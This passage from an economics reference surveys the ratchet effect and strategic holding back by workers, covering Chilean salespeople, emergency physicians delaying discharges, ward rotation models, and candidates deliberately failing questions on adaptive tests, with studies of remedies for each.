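| The worker's own output | 29.4 | 71% |
| The group's output | 33.5 | 29% |
| The group's output, after three minutes of discussion | 31.7 | 53% |

When workers were judged as a group, they almost stopped holding back, because each could rely on the others to do it and keep the pay rate up. Much of the holding back returned after they talked briefly. The tree planters fit this pattern, since their manager judged average output and they could talk to one another. On both blocks, they held back more on the second day than on the first. A firm whose workers see each other every day probably can't rely on group targets alone to prevent this.

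Holding back also gave the students less practice. Those on the fixed rate improved from 34.6 envelopes in the first period to 44.7 in the second, and Cardella and Depew found that workers who restricted their output were less productive later. A planner worried about the skills lost through transfers should therefore also count the skills workers fail to develop while holding back.

The losses can be large in ordinary firms. Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, studied about 600 salespeople at CCU, Chile's largest drinks company. In some units, supervisors had set sales goals as they saw fit, and some raised them after good months much more than others did. In August 2016 the company put these units on the formula it already used elsewhere:

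goal = 0.25 × last month's sales + 0.15 × sales two months ago + 0.10 × sales three months ago + 0.50 × sales twelve months ago

The change made goals respond less to past sales for some salespeople and more for others. By comparing them, Bojilov and colleagues estimate that reducing supervisors' ratcheting by one standard deviation raised sales by 19 percent on average. They estimate that eliminating it would raise sales by 34 to 39 percent, which they treat as an upper limit because no firm could credibly promise to ignore past sales forever. Going from no ratcheting to a little reduced sales by about twice as much as going from an average amount to a lot.

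The formula itself still penalizes good sales. Its weights add up to 1, so an extra sale this month raises later goals by one sale in total. If pay depended on sales minus the goal, a patient salesperson who stayed for a year would gain nothing from the extra sale. (This is this reference's simplification; CCU's commission depends on the ratio of sales to the goal.) Under the formula, daily sales were 8 percent lower once someone had reached 80 to 90 percent of the monthly goal, and 27 percent lower beyond 120 percent. Commission stops rising at 125 percent, so the 27 percent drop may partly reflect how little there was left to earn.

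Some people respond less strongly. *The Ratchet Effect* (2022) used nine annual surveys to study executives and other senior managers. Their targets rose after good performance, but the paper rejects the hypothesis that this weakened their incentives. *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023) reports experiments in which complicated pay schemes led people to work harder than fully rational workers would, because they missed part of the incentive to hold back.

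In *Gaming against Managers in Incentive Systems*, Cooper and colleagues (1999) had Chinese students and managers play a game between planners and firms. The players learned to conceal their productivity only gradually, and never completely. Describing the game as one between planners and managers made the real managers play more strategically but had little effect on the students.

### Rotation as a way to learn who is good at what

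Firms also rotate workers to find out where they are most useful. Ortega (2001), in *Job Rotation as a Learning Mechanism*, compares rotation with keeping each employee in one job. The firm learns more about its employees' productivity and each job's profitability when it rotates them, and rotation is more useful when the firm knows less to begin with. Eriksson and Ortega (2006), in *The Adoption of Job Rotation*, used data on Danish firms to test this explanation and two others: that rotation makes employees more versatile and that it relieves boredom. The three explanations did not include preventing the ratchet effect.

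Suppose, in another invented example, that Carla produces 10 units in plant A and Dina produces 6 in plant B. The planner can't tell whether the difference is due to the managers or the plants, so she has them swap plants. If plant A still produces 10 and plant B still produces 6, the difference is due to the plants. If Carla produces 10 in plant B and Dina produces 6 in plant A, it is due to the managers.

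This works only if both do their best. Suppose Carla could produce 10 units in either plant and Dina 6, and plant B's units are worth slightly more, so Carla should work there. If she prefers plant A, she can deliberately produce only 6 in plant B after the swap, and the planner will send her back, just as worker 1 escaped task 2 in the two-worker example.

According to Ortega, rotation is most valuable when the firm knows little, but that is also when a worker can most easily mislead it. Models of rotation as learning can omit this problem. Brilon (2014), for instance, studies which workers an employer should reassign or promote after seeing them in different jobs, but deliberately leaves out their incentives to make an effort.

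The two purposes of rotation can therefore conflict. Fixing Carla's next job in advance would stop her from holding back, but what rotation reveals about her could then not guide that assignment. Ickes and Samuelson's planner avoids this conflict because she wants to learn about the plants and can use that knowledge without changing anyone's next job.

A planner can also learn from workers' choices. Arya and Mittendorf (2006), in *Using Optional Job Rotation Programs to Gauge On-the-Job Learning*, consider employees who have learned skills that other firms might pay for. The employer wants to match their pay to those skills, and offers them the option of a different job within the firm. New tasks are difficult, so an employee's decision to take one can indicate how much she has learned.

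For example, suppose the new job pays 12, and the effort it takes costs a skilled employee 8 and an unskilled one 14. (The numbers are again this reference's own.) Moving is then worth 4 to the skilled employee and −2 to the unskilled one, so if staying is worth 3 to either of them, only the skilled employee moves. The employer learns who is skilled without relying on past output, and an employee who has learned a lot gains by showing it.

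*Private Information and Intertemporal Job Assignments* examines whether a firm should switch people between projects partway through. A newcomer doesn't know how the project has gone so far, so she can't adjust her effort to it, but her ignorance can also make her easier to motivate. Here too, the answer depends on whether workers can choose between contracts. If they can't and are risk-neutral, the firm does better to leave them where they are, but if it can offer them a full menu of contracts, switching is always optimal.

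## Emergency physicians who delay discharging patients

A worker can also hold back by taking longer than she needs to. The benefit can come sooner than it did for Soviet managers, who got an easier target the next year if they produced less this year. An emergency physician who keeps a patient for an extra half hour may avoid being assigned the next patient that same afternoon.

Chan (2016), in *Teamwork and Moral Hazard*, compared two ways of assigning patients in the emergency department of a large teaching hospital. In one, a triage nurse chose a physician for each patient. In the other, the nurse sent patients to an area where two physicians divided them between themselves. Most of the physicians worked under both systems, and patients' stays were 11 to 15 percent shorter when the physicians divided the patients. Chan attributes essentially all of this difference to physicians who delayed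 discharges to avoid new patients when the nurse was choosing, which he calls "foot-dragging". The details below come from an earlier version of the study, *Teamwork and Moral Hazard among Emergency Department Physicians* (Chan, 2014).

### How keeping one patient keeps the next one away

The nurse wants to give each new patient to the physician with the least to do. She can't easily tell how much care a physician's patients still need, but a computer shows her how many he has. If he has finished treating a patient but hasn't written the discharge order, that patient is still included in the count. He looks busier than he is, so the next patient is more likely to go to his colleague.

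The hospital paid physicians a salary plus a 10 percent bonus for productivity, so a physician who delayed discharges lost at most part of the bonus. Chan points out that if physicians wanted more patients, for example because the bonus was much larger, the incentive would reverse and busy physicians would try to look free.

In Chan's model, two physicians have one patient each. Some patients are quick cases and others are slow ones, and the nurse can't tell which is which. A new patient arrives at a random moment between the time a quick case should be finished and the time a slow one should be. A physician with a quick case keeps his patient too long by

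extra time = K × (π − ½) / (2Δ)

K is the burden on a physician of getting the new patient, and Δ is how much longer a slow case takes than a quick one. π is the probability that the nurse assigns the new patient to the physician who is free when the other still has a patient. The burden of delaying is the square of the extra time. If π is one half, the nurse is ignoring who looks busy, and the physician has no reason to delay.

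Suppose quick cases take one hour, slow cases take two, and K is 3. One physician has a quick case and the other a slow one, so the new patient should go to the first. (The numbers are this reference's own.)

| How often the nurse picks the physician with no patient | Extra time on the quick case | How often the new patient goes to the right physician |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 45 minutes | 62.5% |
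| Five times in six | 30 minutes | 66.7% |
| Half the time | None | 50% |

The nurse does best by committing to ignore some of what she sees. This commitment is hard to keep because once one of the two physicians has discharged his patient, she knows for certain that he is less busy than the other.

Physicians who divide the patients themselves may not need such a promise. If both know who is less busy, the less busy physician takes the new patient at once, because he knows his colleague has more to lose by taking the patient and will wait longer. He gains nothing by keeping a finished patient. But if neither knows how busy the other is, each may leave the new patient waiting, hoping the other will step in. Chan calls this free-riding, and it could cancel out the benefit of letting physicians divide the patients.

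### Comparing the two systems

The department had two treatment areas, Alpha and Bravo. Physicians in Alpha had always divided patients between themselves. In Bravo, each physician had separate beds, so the nurse who chose a patient's bed also chose the physician. Bravo was getting busier and the hospital wanted more flexibility, so in March 2010 it let the physicians there share all the beds. From then on, they also divided patients between themselves. Staff didn't see this as a major change, and pay, schedules and staffing stayed the same.

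Chan used six years of records, covering 380,699 visits, to compare the change in length of stay in Bravo with the change in Alpha. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes lasting differences between the two areas and any trend they share. Of the 92 physicians, 75 worked under both systems, so he could also compare the same physician, nurse and resident (a doctor in training) under each. He adjusted for patients' age, diagnoses and severity. He measured each stay from the patient's arrival in the area to the discharge order, which leaves out any wait for a hospital bed.

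Stays fell by 20 to 25 minutes per patient, or 10 to 14 percent. The percentages are this reference's exact conversion of Chan's logarithmic estimates, which would otherwise read as 11 to 15 percent. The gain is about the difference between an average physician and one who is a standard deviation faster. Chan estimates that it could save the hospital $570,000 a year in physicians' pay.

Because only one area changed, the comparison can't separate the new system's effect from that of anything else that happened in Bravo in March 2010. As a check, Chan repeated the analysis as if the switch had happened in other months or in Alpha, and the result for the real switch stood out clearly from the others. The true effect may also be larger than his estimate, because Bravo was receiving more patients and sicker ones over time, and faster work there probably relieved Alpha as well.

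In May 2011 the hospital tried the reverse change, giving the nurse control in both areas. It found that efficiency fell significantly and undid the change in January 2012. Chan leaves this period out of the comparison because both areas switched at once and a third area opened in the same month.

### Longer stays when more patients are on the way

Chan's most direct evidence of foot-dragging comes from examining when physicians would benefit from it. A physician who discharges a patient gets a break if nobody is waiting, but gets another patient almost immediately if the waiting room is full. A physician who wants to avoid new patients should therefore keep his current ones longer when more people arrive at the department, even before the nurse assigns them to an area.

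When the nurse assigned patients, each additional arrival in the previous hour lengthened stays by 0.6 percent. At the average of about 15.6 arrivals an hour, this implies an effect of roughly 9 percent, or most of the gap between the two systems (again this reference's arithmetic). When physicians divided the patients themselves, arrivals did not affect length of stay.

After Chan accounted for this response, the remaining difference between the systems was close to zero. But the margin of error was about eight percentage points either way, so other causes may have contributed.

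Crowding in the department doesn't explain the longer stays, because it should have lengthened them under both systems. The physicians' own workload doesn't explain them either. Arriving patients could go to either area, so total arrivals at the department were only weakly related to the number of patients who reached a particular physician's area. Chan could therefore control for that number, and doing so barely changed the estimates.

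### What colleagues can see

Physicians who work side by side can see whether a colleague is talking to nurses, or whether staff keep going into his patient's room. The triage nurse is often in another room, according to Stanford FSI's *Increasing efficiency in the ER though teamwork among physicians*. To test whether being seen by a colleague matters, Chan used the two or three hours of some shifts when a physician had no colleague in his area.

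| Situation | Change in length of stay for each extra arrival per hour |
|---|---|
| No colleague in the same area, but another physician elsewhere in the department | +1.8% |
| Colleague present, nurse assigns patients | +0.9% |
| Colleague present, physicians divide patients | −0.2% |
| No other physician in the department | −0.2%, not statistically significant |

The last row is a useful check because a physician alone in the department will get every new patient whatever he does, so he has no reason to delay. A physician who is alone only in his area can still push work onto a colleague elsewhere, and he delays the most. This is true even in Alpha, because when only one physician is there, the nurse is in effect choosing the physician.

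A colleague's presence also reduces delays when the nurse assigns the patients and the colleague has no say. In a separate estimate for the nurse's system alone, each extra arrival lengthened stays by 3 percent when no colleague was present and 0.6 percent when one was. Senior colleagues had a larger effect. Physicians apparently don't want their colleagues to see them stalling. Battiston, Blanes i Vidal and Lucchese found that emergency staff worked more unpaid overtime to discharge patients promptly, but only when this helped fellow employees, which suggests that staff also care about their colleagues.

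Physicians also seem to use what they see when they divide patients among themselves. Under both systems, the physician with fewer patients was more likely to get the next one, but this tendency was stronger when physicians decided. This fits the model, in which the nurse gives less weight to patient counts because physicians can inflate them.

Bravo's physicians took a few months to stop foot-dragging after the switch. For about the first three months, the physician who had more patients was more likely to get the next one. Chan suggests that colleagues may have recognized the stalling and refused new patients, leaving the staller to take them. He can't prove that this was punishment, and the pattern weakens once he accounts for physicians who kept to their old beds out of habit.

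### Better matching, free-riding and the quality of care

Chan found no significant difference between the two systems in the tests and treatments physicians ordered, in costs or in hospital admissions. These should have differed if physicians who chose their own patients worked faster because they picked cases that suited them. Better matching also wouldn't explain why stays under the nurse's system grew longer as the waiting room filled. Free-riding doesn't seem to have been a problem when physicians divided the work themselves, since patients waited no longer for a physician's first order than they did under the nurse's system.

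The similar care suggests that patients under the nurse's system did not benefit from their longer stays. Revenue averaged about $92 per patient and differed by only 51 cents between the systems. Deaths within 30 days and return visits within 14 days did not differ significantly either, but these estimates are less precise. Chan could rule out a rise in mortality of 0.8 percentage points, but that would be a large rise when only 2 percent of patients die.

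Silver (2020), in *Haste or Waste?*, found that some groups of colleagues led emergency physicians to work faster but also to order fewer tests, and that more patients died as a result of these cutbacks. In Chan's hospital, by contrast, physicians ordered just as much after they sped up. A planner who tries to shorten stays should therefore track tests and treatments as well as length of stay.

*The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* examines an emergency department where average stays were 17 percent shorter when each physician had a separate queue than when the physicians drew from a common one. With a common queue, a physician got the next patient when he became available, so he could leave work to his colleagues by slowing down, whereas with a separate queue he kept his own patients waiting. This result is compatible with Chan's study, although it looks at first like evidence against sharing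 patients. The important factor in both hospitals was probably whether a slow physician could pass work to someone else.

### A slowdown that may be worth tolerating

Emergency physicians also accept fewer patients as the end of a shift approaches, and almost none in the last two or three hours, but Chan (2015), in *The Efficiency of Slacking Off*, reaches a different conclusion about this slowdown. Physicians normally have to finish treating anyone they accept, and they report often staying two to three hours late without extra pay. When no colleague is due to take over the area, the triage nurse also sends them fewer patients.

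Making physicians accept more patients near the end of a shift would be expensive, because physicians in a hurry use tests and hospital beds in place of their own time. Patients who arrive in the last hour have stays about 44 percent shorter than those who arrive seven or more hours before the shift ends. Physicians order 1.4 more tests and treatments for them (the average is 13.5) and are 5.7 percentage points more likely to admit them (the average is 27 percent). Their hospital costs are about 21 percent higher.

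Differences between patients don't seem to explain the extra tests and admissions at the end of a shift. *Association of Clinical Characteristics With Variation in Emergency Physician Preferences for Patients* reports that patients seen at the end of a shift were on average 5.1 years younger and less seriously ill than those seen at the start. This pattern is faint in Chan's data, and healthier patients should need fewer tests and admissions. The extra tests and admissions also disappeared in shifts where a colleague had arrived well before the end, which gave the physician time to wind down.

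Chan simulated shifts with more or fewer patients assigned late in the shift, and added up the costs of physicians' time, patients' time and hospital resources. Both alternatives cost more than the existing arrangement. Assigning enough of these patients to keep a physician an extra hour added about $5,500 in hospital costs per shift, while an hour of a physician's time cost about $120. The existing slowdown was therefore close to *second-best*, the best the hospital could do given that it can't control how physicians treat the patients they accept.

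The simulations extrapolate the cost of rushing to shifts with more late patients than Chan observed, so the exact figures are uncertain. They also assume that rushing doesn't harm patients' health. If it does, the case for tolerating the slowdown is stronger.

The result may not apply to hospitals where physicians routinely hand their remaining patients to a colleague. *Impact of Physician Patient Load on Imaging Use in the Emergency Department* describes one such hospital, where physicians ordered less imaging later in their shifts. They may have been reluctant to leave a colleague with pending results, but the study couldn't separate this from the effect of a growing workload.

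Physicians near the end of a shift openly turn patients away instead of pretending to be busy, so they aren't quite holding back. But a manager who looked only at patients per hour would see low output both from them and from physicians who are stalling. Pressing physicians to see more patients would help if they were stalling but backfire if they were winding down.

### When rest is the only reward

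Whole hospital wards can delay discharges too. *Clerks* (Eliaz, Fershtman and Frug, 2025) describes a case at Haemek, an Israeli public hospital, where the emergency room sent each patient to whichever ward had a free bed. Administrators suspected that wards were keeping patients who had already recovered, since these needed less care than new ones. They began assigning patients to wards in a fixed rotation, whether or not the next ward had a free bed. If it had none, the patient stayed in another ward, but staff from the assigned ward still provided the care.

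Within two months, the average stay fell from five days to about four. The account comes from a newspaper and has no comparison group, so other changes may have helped. But the drop makes sense, because a ward could no longer avoid new patients by delaying discharges.

Eliaz and colleagues then ask what a planner can achieve when pay is fixed, time off is the only reward, and the planner sees only when a worker releases a task, not when the worker finished it. Ji and Vong's manager also rewarded people with rest, but could see whether the work had gone well.

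In the model, there are more workers than work stations, such as service windows. The planner has to keep every station occupied, because customers in a queue would object to an empty window. Each task takes a random amount of time, and a worker's costs are:

- K for starting a task
- c per hour while working on it
- d per hour, which is less than c, while sitting on a finished task
- nothing while resting

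Under *simple rotation*, a worker who releases a task rests until everyone ahead of him in the queue has taken a turn. If he delays releasing it, he avoids the next task but doesn't get a proper rest.

Consider two very patient workers who share one station, and suppose tasks take T hours on average. A worker who releases his task rests for T hours while the other works, and then spends another T hours on his next task. That costs him K + cT. If he sat on the finished task for the same 2T hours, it would cost him 2dT. He therefore releases it if

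2dT ≥ K + cT

(This simplified condition is this reference's own version of the one in the paper, and so are the numbers in the examples below.)

Suppose K is 1, c is 3 and d is 2. If tasks take two hours, the burden of sitting on a finished task is 8 and the burden of releasing it is 7, so workers release tasks as soon as they finish them. If tasks take half an hour, the burdens are 2 and 2.5, so workers delay releasing them. Faster work shortens everyone's rest, but starting a new task is as much trouble as before. In this example, simple rotation works only if tasks take at least an hour.

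### Why faster workers alternate between work and delay

Fast workers need more rest than their colleagues' working time provides. In the best possible scheme, they get the extra rest by holding finished tasks for a while before releasing them. If tasks take half an hour and each worker waits 15 minutes before releasing a finished one, a colleague's turn lasts 45 minutes instead of 30. A worker who held a finished task through this longer break and the next half-hour task would now lose 2.5, the same as by releasing it.

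Each worker's delay gives the other extra rest. The planner doesn't have to enforce the delay, because a worker who has finished a task is equally happy to wait or to release it. If the planner eliminated the delays, neither worker would have enough reason to release finished tasks.

With more workers, one pause can give a longer break to everyone who is resting, so the workers don't need to pause before every release. With four workers and two stations, they release the first two tasks without delay, then pause before the first task of each later pair and release the second without a planned pause. Delays at the start would be wasted, because they would give rest to workers who haven't yet done anything to earn it.

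The worker at the other station complicates this because he may finish during the pause. If he does, he keeps holding his finished task after his colleague releases one, for a random time that averages as long as a whole task. It then makes no difference to everyone else whether he is still working or only appears to be. People waiting in the queue have no reason to guess, because they can expect the same amount of rest either way. Eliaz and colleagues prove that no other assignment rule produces more.

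### More workers or better ones

The delays use up much of the benefit of faster work. In the example with two workers and one station, output changes with speed as follows:

| Time per task | Delay before release | Tasks per hour without delay | Actual tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 hour | None | 1 | 1 |
| 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 2 | 1.33 |
| 15 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 4 | 1.6 |
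| Almost none | 30 minutes | No limit | 2 |

Faster workers produce more, but never more than two tasks an hour. With a third worker, the station can reach that rate even if all three have ordinary skill. If each takes half an hour per task, simple rotation gives each enough rest to release tasks immediately. Eliaz and colleagues give an example with three stations, where six workers of moderate speed produce as much as five who are infinitely fast.

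More stations can even reduce output. Suppose three workers take ten minutes per task. They complete about 3.4 tasks an hour with one station but only about 1.7 with two. With two stations, one person rests at any time instead of two, so the group has less rest to offer as a reward and needs longer delays.

These results depend on an endless supply of tasks. When customers arrive irregularly, fast workers also get to rest while the queue is empty, and Eliaz and colleagues expect a larger workforce to be less of an advantage. The results also depend on the rule against empty stations. If the planner can close a station at a low enough cost, closing it for a while is better than having someone sit there with a finished task.

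The model also assumes that people can't avoid the work. If they can, a delay after finishing no longer works, because a reward large enough to make someone do the task is more than enough to make them release it. In the case Eliaz and colleagues solve, with two workers and one station, the idle spell has to come before the work.

Rest also tempts people to release tasks too early. A hospital could respond by assigning a returning patient, and all later patients, to the physician who discharged him. This deters early discharges only if enough of the patients discharged early come back. If somewhat fewer do, the hospital could still prevent early discharges by also requiring a minimum time per patient, but then even slow physicians would have to wait before discharging some patients who are ready to leave.

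### Letting colleagues decide or promising rest

Under rotation, the planner needs to know only whose turn it is, but the method ignores how busy each physician is at the moment. In the earlier example of two physicians with one quick case and one slow one, taking turns would give the new patient to the right physician only half the time. A nurse who made the best use of the patient count would be right two-thirds of the time, and colleagues who could see each other's workload would always be right. Ignoring current workload probably matters less for wards, where quick and slow cases tend to average out, than for a physician with one critically ill patient.

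Rest also requires the planner to employ more people than can work at once, and fast workers still hold on to finished tasks part of the time. The hospital in Chan's study made its change with the same staff and at almost no cost.

Assignment by colleagues works only if they can see each other's work and don't all agree to slow down. Chan notes that physicians who colluded completely could delay discharges just as much when they divided the patients among themselves. Collusion was evidently not a serious problem in his hospital, but it might be in a small team that has worked together for years.

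Workers also differ in speed, which colleagues can adjust for more easily than a fixed rotation can. A planner who relies on rest can't give all the work to the faster of two workers, because that worker would never get a break. In the case Eliaz et al. solve, where simple rotation would already prevent delays, the best rule sometimes gives the faster worker two tasks in a row and sometimes lets him rest. The planner has to know both workers' speeds to set the odds of each.

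A hospital that wants a nurse to keep assigning patients could have physicians work in the same room. In Chan's separate estimate for the nurse's system, a colleague's presence reduced the response to new arrivals by about four-fifths. This wouldn't work for a call centre whose staff work from home, because nobody can see whether a colleague is still on a case. A rotation with guaranteed breaks is likely to work better there than asking staff to divide the calls themselves.

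## Adaptive tests and deliberately failing the first questions

An adaptive test chooses each question based on the candidate's earlier answers, so it assigns work by past output, with the examiner as planner. A candidate may be able to avoid hard questions by deliberately getting an early one wrong, much as physicians avoided new patients by looking busy.

Suppose a test has two questions and only the second one counts. (The test, its candidate and the calculations about them are this reference's own.) A right answer to the first question leads to a hard question, and a wrong answer leads to an easy one. Eva has an 80 percent chance of getting the first question right, a 40 percent chance on the hard question and a 90 percent chance on the easy one. If she tries on both, she passes with probability

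0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5

If she gets the first question wrong on purpose, she passes with probability 0.9.

The examiner could give more points for the hard question. Eva would then try on the first question if the hard one were worth at least 2.25 times as many points as the easy one, because she is 2.25 times as likely to get the easy one right. But a weaker candidate with a 10 percent chance on the hard question and a 60 percent chance on the easy one would still fail on purpose unless the hard question were worth at least six times as much.

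Real adaptive tests usually avoid this problem by estimating ability from all the answers and the difficulty of every question. In the simplest version, the Rasch model,

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Ability and difficulty are both measured in logits. A candidate has an even chance on a question that matches her ability, and a 73 percent chance on one that is a logit easier. If Eva's ability is 0, her chances imply difficulties of −1.39 for the first question, 0.41 for the hard one and −2.20 for the easy one. The examiner's estimate is the ability that makes her answers most likely. With one right answer and one wrong, the estimate is halfway between the two difficulties.

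| Eva's answers | Estimated ability | Probability if she tries | Probability if she fails the first on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| First right, hard one right | Top of the scale | 32% | 0% |
| First right, hard one wrong | −0.49 | 48% | 0% |
| First wrong, easy one right | −1.79 | 18% | 90% |
| Both wrong | Bottom of the scale | 2% | 10% |

Eva now does better by trying, whatever score she needs, and so does any other candidate, because a right first answer always leads to a higher estimate than a wrong one. Eva can still get the easy question by failing the first, but doing so no longer helps her.

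### Failing first and correcting the answers later

Failing on purpose becomes more attractive if candidates can go back and change their answers. A candidate could deliberately get every question wrong, so that the software keeps choosing easier ones, and then correct all the answers before submitting. Researchers call this the Wainer strategy, after the statistician Howard Wainer, who described it in 1993.

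Gershon and Bergstrom (1995), in *CAT and Test-Wiseness*, examined an extreme case in which a candidate deliberately fails all 30 questions of an adaptive test and then goes back to correct them. The most anyone could gain was 0.2 logits, enough to raise the chance of answering a question correctly from 50 to 55 percent, and only weaker candidates could gain even that. Strong candidates lost, because a perfect set of answers to very easy questions isn't evidence of high ability. A single mistake on review usually left a candidate worse off than if she had answered honestly. If she ran out of time or left without making the corrections, she could lose 8 logits or more. Her score would then imply a chance of about 1 in 3,000 on a question she would actually get right half the time.

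Cui, Liu and colleagues (2018) later found the opposite pattern in *Comparison of Algorithms that Allow Item Review in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, which simulated 10,000 candidates taking a 30-question test. When candidates could change any answer, strong ones tended to gain from the Wainer strategy and weak ones tended to lose.

The scoring probably explains why strong candidates gained. Cui and colleagues gave everyone who answered all their questions correctly the top ability score of 3.5, however easy the questions were, so an able candidate could get the top score by steering the test towards easy questions and answering them all correctly. Eva's test has the same flaw, since the score for a perfect set of answers here ignores difficulty.

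The losses of weak candidates may come from a different assumption in the simulation, that a candidate's chance of getting a question wrong on purpose equals her chance of getting it right. Someone with a 30 percent chance of a right answer who tried to fail would therefore answer correctly by accident 70 percent of the time, and the software would send her harder questions. But a real candidate who knows nothing about a question with five options will get it wrong 80 percent of the time by guessing. The assumption may also explain why random first answers raised scores by an average of 0.21 standard deviations of ability, compared with 0.13 for deliberately wrong ones.

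Evidence from real candidates is also mixed. Vispoel, Rocklin and colleagues (1999) used simulations and live tests in *Can Examinees Use a Review Option to Obtain Positively Biased Ability Estimates* and found that the strategy raised some scores and lowered others. The result depended on factors including the scoring method, the candidate's ability and how well she carried out the strategy.

If test takers can't go back and correct their answers, deliberately failing the first questions just lowers their scores. Rulison and Loken (2009), in *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up*, showed that able students who make early mistakes can end up with scores well below their ability, even on tests with 45 questions. Lucky guesses by weak students at the start distort scores much less. They also found that scores recover faster if the scoring model allows for able people missing questions they should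 get right. That is fairer to students who slip by accident, but it also reduces the penalty for failing on purpose.

### Limits on going back

The simplest remedy is to forbid changes to answers. NCSBN, which runs the NCLEX licensing exam for nurses, doesn't let candidates skip questions or return to them, because each response helps select the next question. Candidates dislike such rules, which also prevent them from fixing honest mistakes.

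The GMAT, a test for business school applicants, lets candidates review as many questions as they want but change only three answers in each section of 20 to 23 questions, according to GMAC's *Exam Structure, Content & Features*. A candidate who answered ten questions in one section wrong on purpose would have to leave at least seven of them wrong.

Another method divides the test into blocks and lets candidates change answers only within the current block. A candidate who fails on purpose has to correct her answers before moving on, so the next block starts from the corrected ones. Cui and colleagues compared several such limits, with every candidate using the version of the Wainer strategy that seemed likely to help most:

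| Changes allowed | Correlation between true and estimated ability | Typical error in estimated ability | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and everyone tries | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Any answer | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Up to five answers, with some later questions left out of the score | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Any answer within each of two blocks | 0.94 | 0.36 | −0.01 |
| Any answer within each of three blocks | 0.96 | 0.28 | −0.01 |
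| Any answer within each of six blocks | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.00 |

The average gain understates the damage because large gains and losses cancel out. The typical error is about four times as large as normal with unrestricted changes, but almost normal with six blocks of five questions.

Some tests choose a whole block of questions before the candidate sees any of it, so failing the first question can't change the rest of the block. The disadvantage is that the test adapts less often. In *Introducing a blocked procedure in nonparametric CD-CAT*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) simulated tests that diagnose which skills a student has mastered. Larger blocks made the diagnosis slightly less accurate, but the difference shrank when the test was longer or the questions were better.

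Blocks don't stop candidates from using the difficulty of the next question as a clue. If it seems easier than the last one, the last answer was probably wrong, and the candidate can go back and try another option. She isn't underperforming on purpose, since she did her best the first time. Cui and colleagues found that this tactic raised scores under every rule that let people change answers, but only by 0.05 on average. Their simulated candidates could always recognize a clear drop in difficulty, but real candidates are not very good at this.

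The examiner can also count a candidate's original answers after she revises them. *Sequential Design for Computerized Adaptive Testing that Allows for Response Revision* (2015) proposes a scoring method for questions with at least three options that gives only partial credit for a corrected answer. It proves that with enough questions the estimate approaches the candidate's true ability, whichever answers she chooses to revise. However, the proof assumes that every answer is a genuine attempt, so it doesn't cover deliberate mistakes. A deliberate mistake would probably make her score too low even if she corrected it, which gives her a reason not to make one. *Statistical Foundations for Computerized Adaptive Testing with Response Revision* (Wang, Fellouris and Chang, 2019) extends the method to more kinds of questions and simulates it under different test-taking strategies.

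### Why a candidate might fail an early task

All these remedies apply to a fixed set of questions. In *Optimal adaptive testing*, Deb and Stewart (2018) ask which tasks an examiner should set, and in what order, when candidates may fail on purpose. Their model also covers promotions and job interviews, where an interviewee might pretend not to know a topic to avoid more damaging questions about it.

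In the model, the examiner sets a fixed number of tasks, one after another, and then passes or fails the candidate. The candidate knows how good she is at each task, and her chance of success is

effort × ability at the task

where effort is between 0 and 1. The examiner sees only successes and failures. She gains 1 by passing a good candidate, loses 1 by passing a bad one and gets nothing by failing anyone. Every candidate wants to pass. Effort costs nothing, so nobody shirks just to save trouble.

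The examiner announces the whole test in advance, including how each result will affect the next task. One of Deb and Stewart's examples has three rounds and two kinds of task. The examiner wants to pass only the experts. (The labels here are this reference's own, as are the pass rates and examiner's payoffs below that the paper doesn't give.)

| | Share of candidates | Chance of success at routine task | Chance of success at specialist task |
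|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| Intermediate | 10% | 85% | 80% |
| Novice | 50% | 80% | 0% |

If everyone always tried, the examiner would do best to start with the specialist task, because anyone who succeeds at it can't be a novice. A candidate who succeeds then has to complete two routine tasks, which experts never fail. A candidate who fails gets a second specialist task. If she succeeds at that, she has to complete one routine task, and if she fails again, she has to complete a third specialist task.

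An intermediate candidate who succeeds at the first task passes with probability 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72 percent. If she fails it, she passes with probability 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 84 percent. She therefore fails the first task on purpose, which lowers the examiner's average payoff from 0.325 to 0.316.

The examiner can prevent this by starting with the routine task and rejecting anyone who fails it. Experts lose nothing, and nobody else can gain by failing. She then sets a specialist task. If the candidate succeeds, the third task is routine, and if not, it is another specialist task. The candidate must succeed at the third task to pass. The examiner's payoff is again almost 0.325. She uses the same two kinds of task as before, but failing the first no longer leads to an easier test.

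### When the most informative task is always best

The examiner has a much simpler solution if one task is more informative than all the others. In statistics, one task is more informative than another if the examiner could reproduce the second task's results by adding noise to the first's. David Blackwell showed in 1953 that nobody can make better decisions with the noisier results. If candidates always try, the examiner should therefore set the most informative task every time.

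Deb and Stewart prove that this remains true with strategic candidates under a condition they call *group monotonicity*, which requires every good candidate to be at least as likely as every bad one to succeed at every task. The examiner then sets the most informative task in every round and passes anyone with enough successes. Candidates have no reason to fail on purpose, because the next task is the same whatever they do and each success can only help them.

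Even if the condition failed, an examiner could use one task throughout, and candidates would still try as long as she rewarded success. The condition ensures that rewarding success favours good candidates.

It also makes it easier to tell which task is more informative. A success has to be at least as strong a sign of a good candidate as a success at the other task, and a failure at least as strong a sign of a bad one. The answer can depend on where the examiner draws the line. Suppose three candidates have the following chances:

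| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 90% | 40% |
| Middle | 80% | 20% |
| Weakest | 20% | 10% |

If the examiner wants to reject only the weakest candidate, task A is more informative. For example, the middle candidate is four times as likely as the weakest to succeed at task A, but only twice as likely to succeed at task B. If the examiner wants to pass only the strongest candidate, neither task is always better, although task B separates the top two more clearly because the strongest is twice as likely as the middle one to succeed at it.

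The result means that if good workers are better at everything, employers can use the most revealing task without worrying that workers will hold back. Employers have to be more careful when workers specialize. The assessment phase in Ahuja and van der Schaar's mechanism also prevents workers from influencing which tasks they try, because everyone tries every task once.

### When a less informative task is better

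If some bad candidates are better than some good ones at a task, the examiner may have to give up information to get honest effort. Deb and Stewart show this with a test that has only one round. Out of 100 candidates, 50 are good, but they come in two kinds with different strengths:

| | Number | Chance at the informative task | Chance at the noisier task |
|---|---|---|---|
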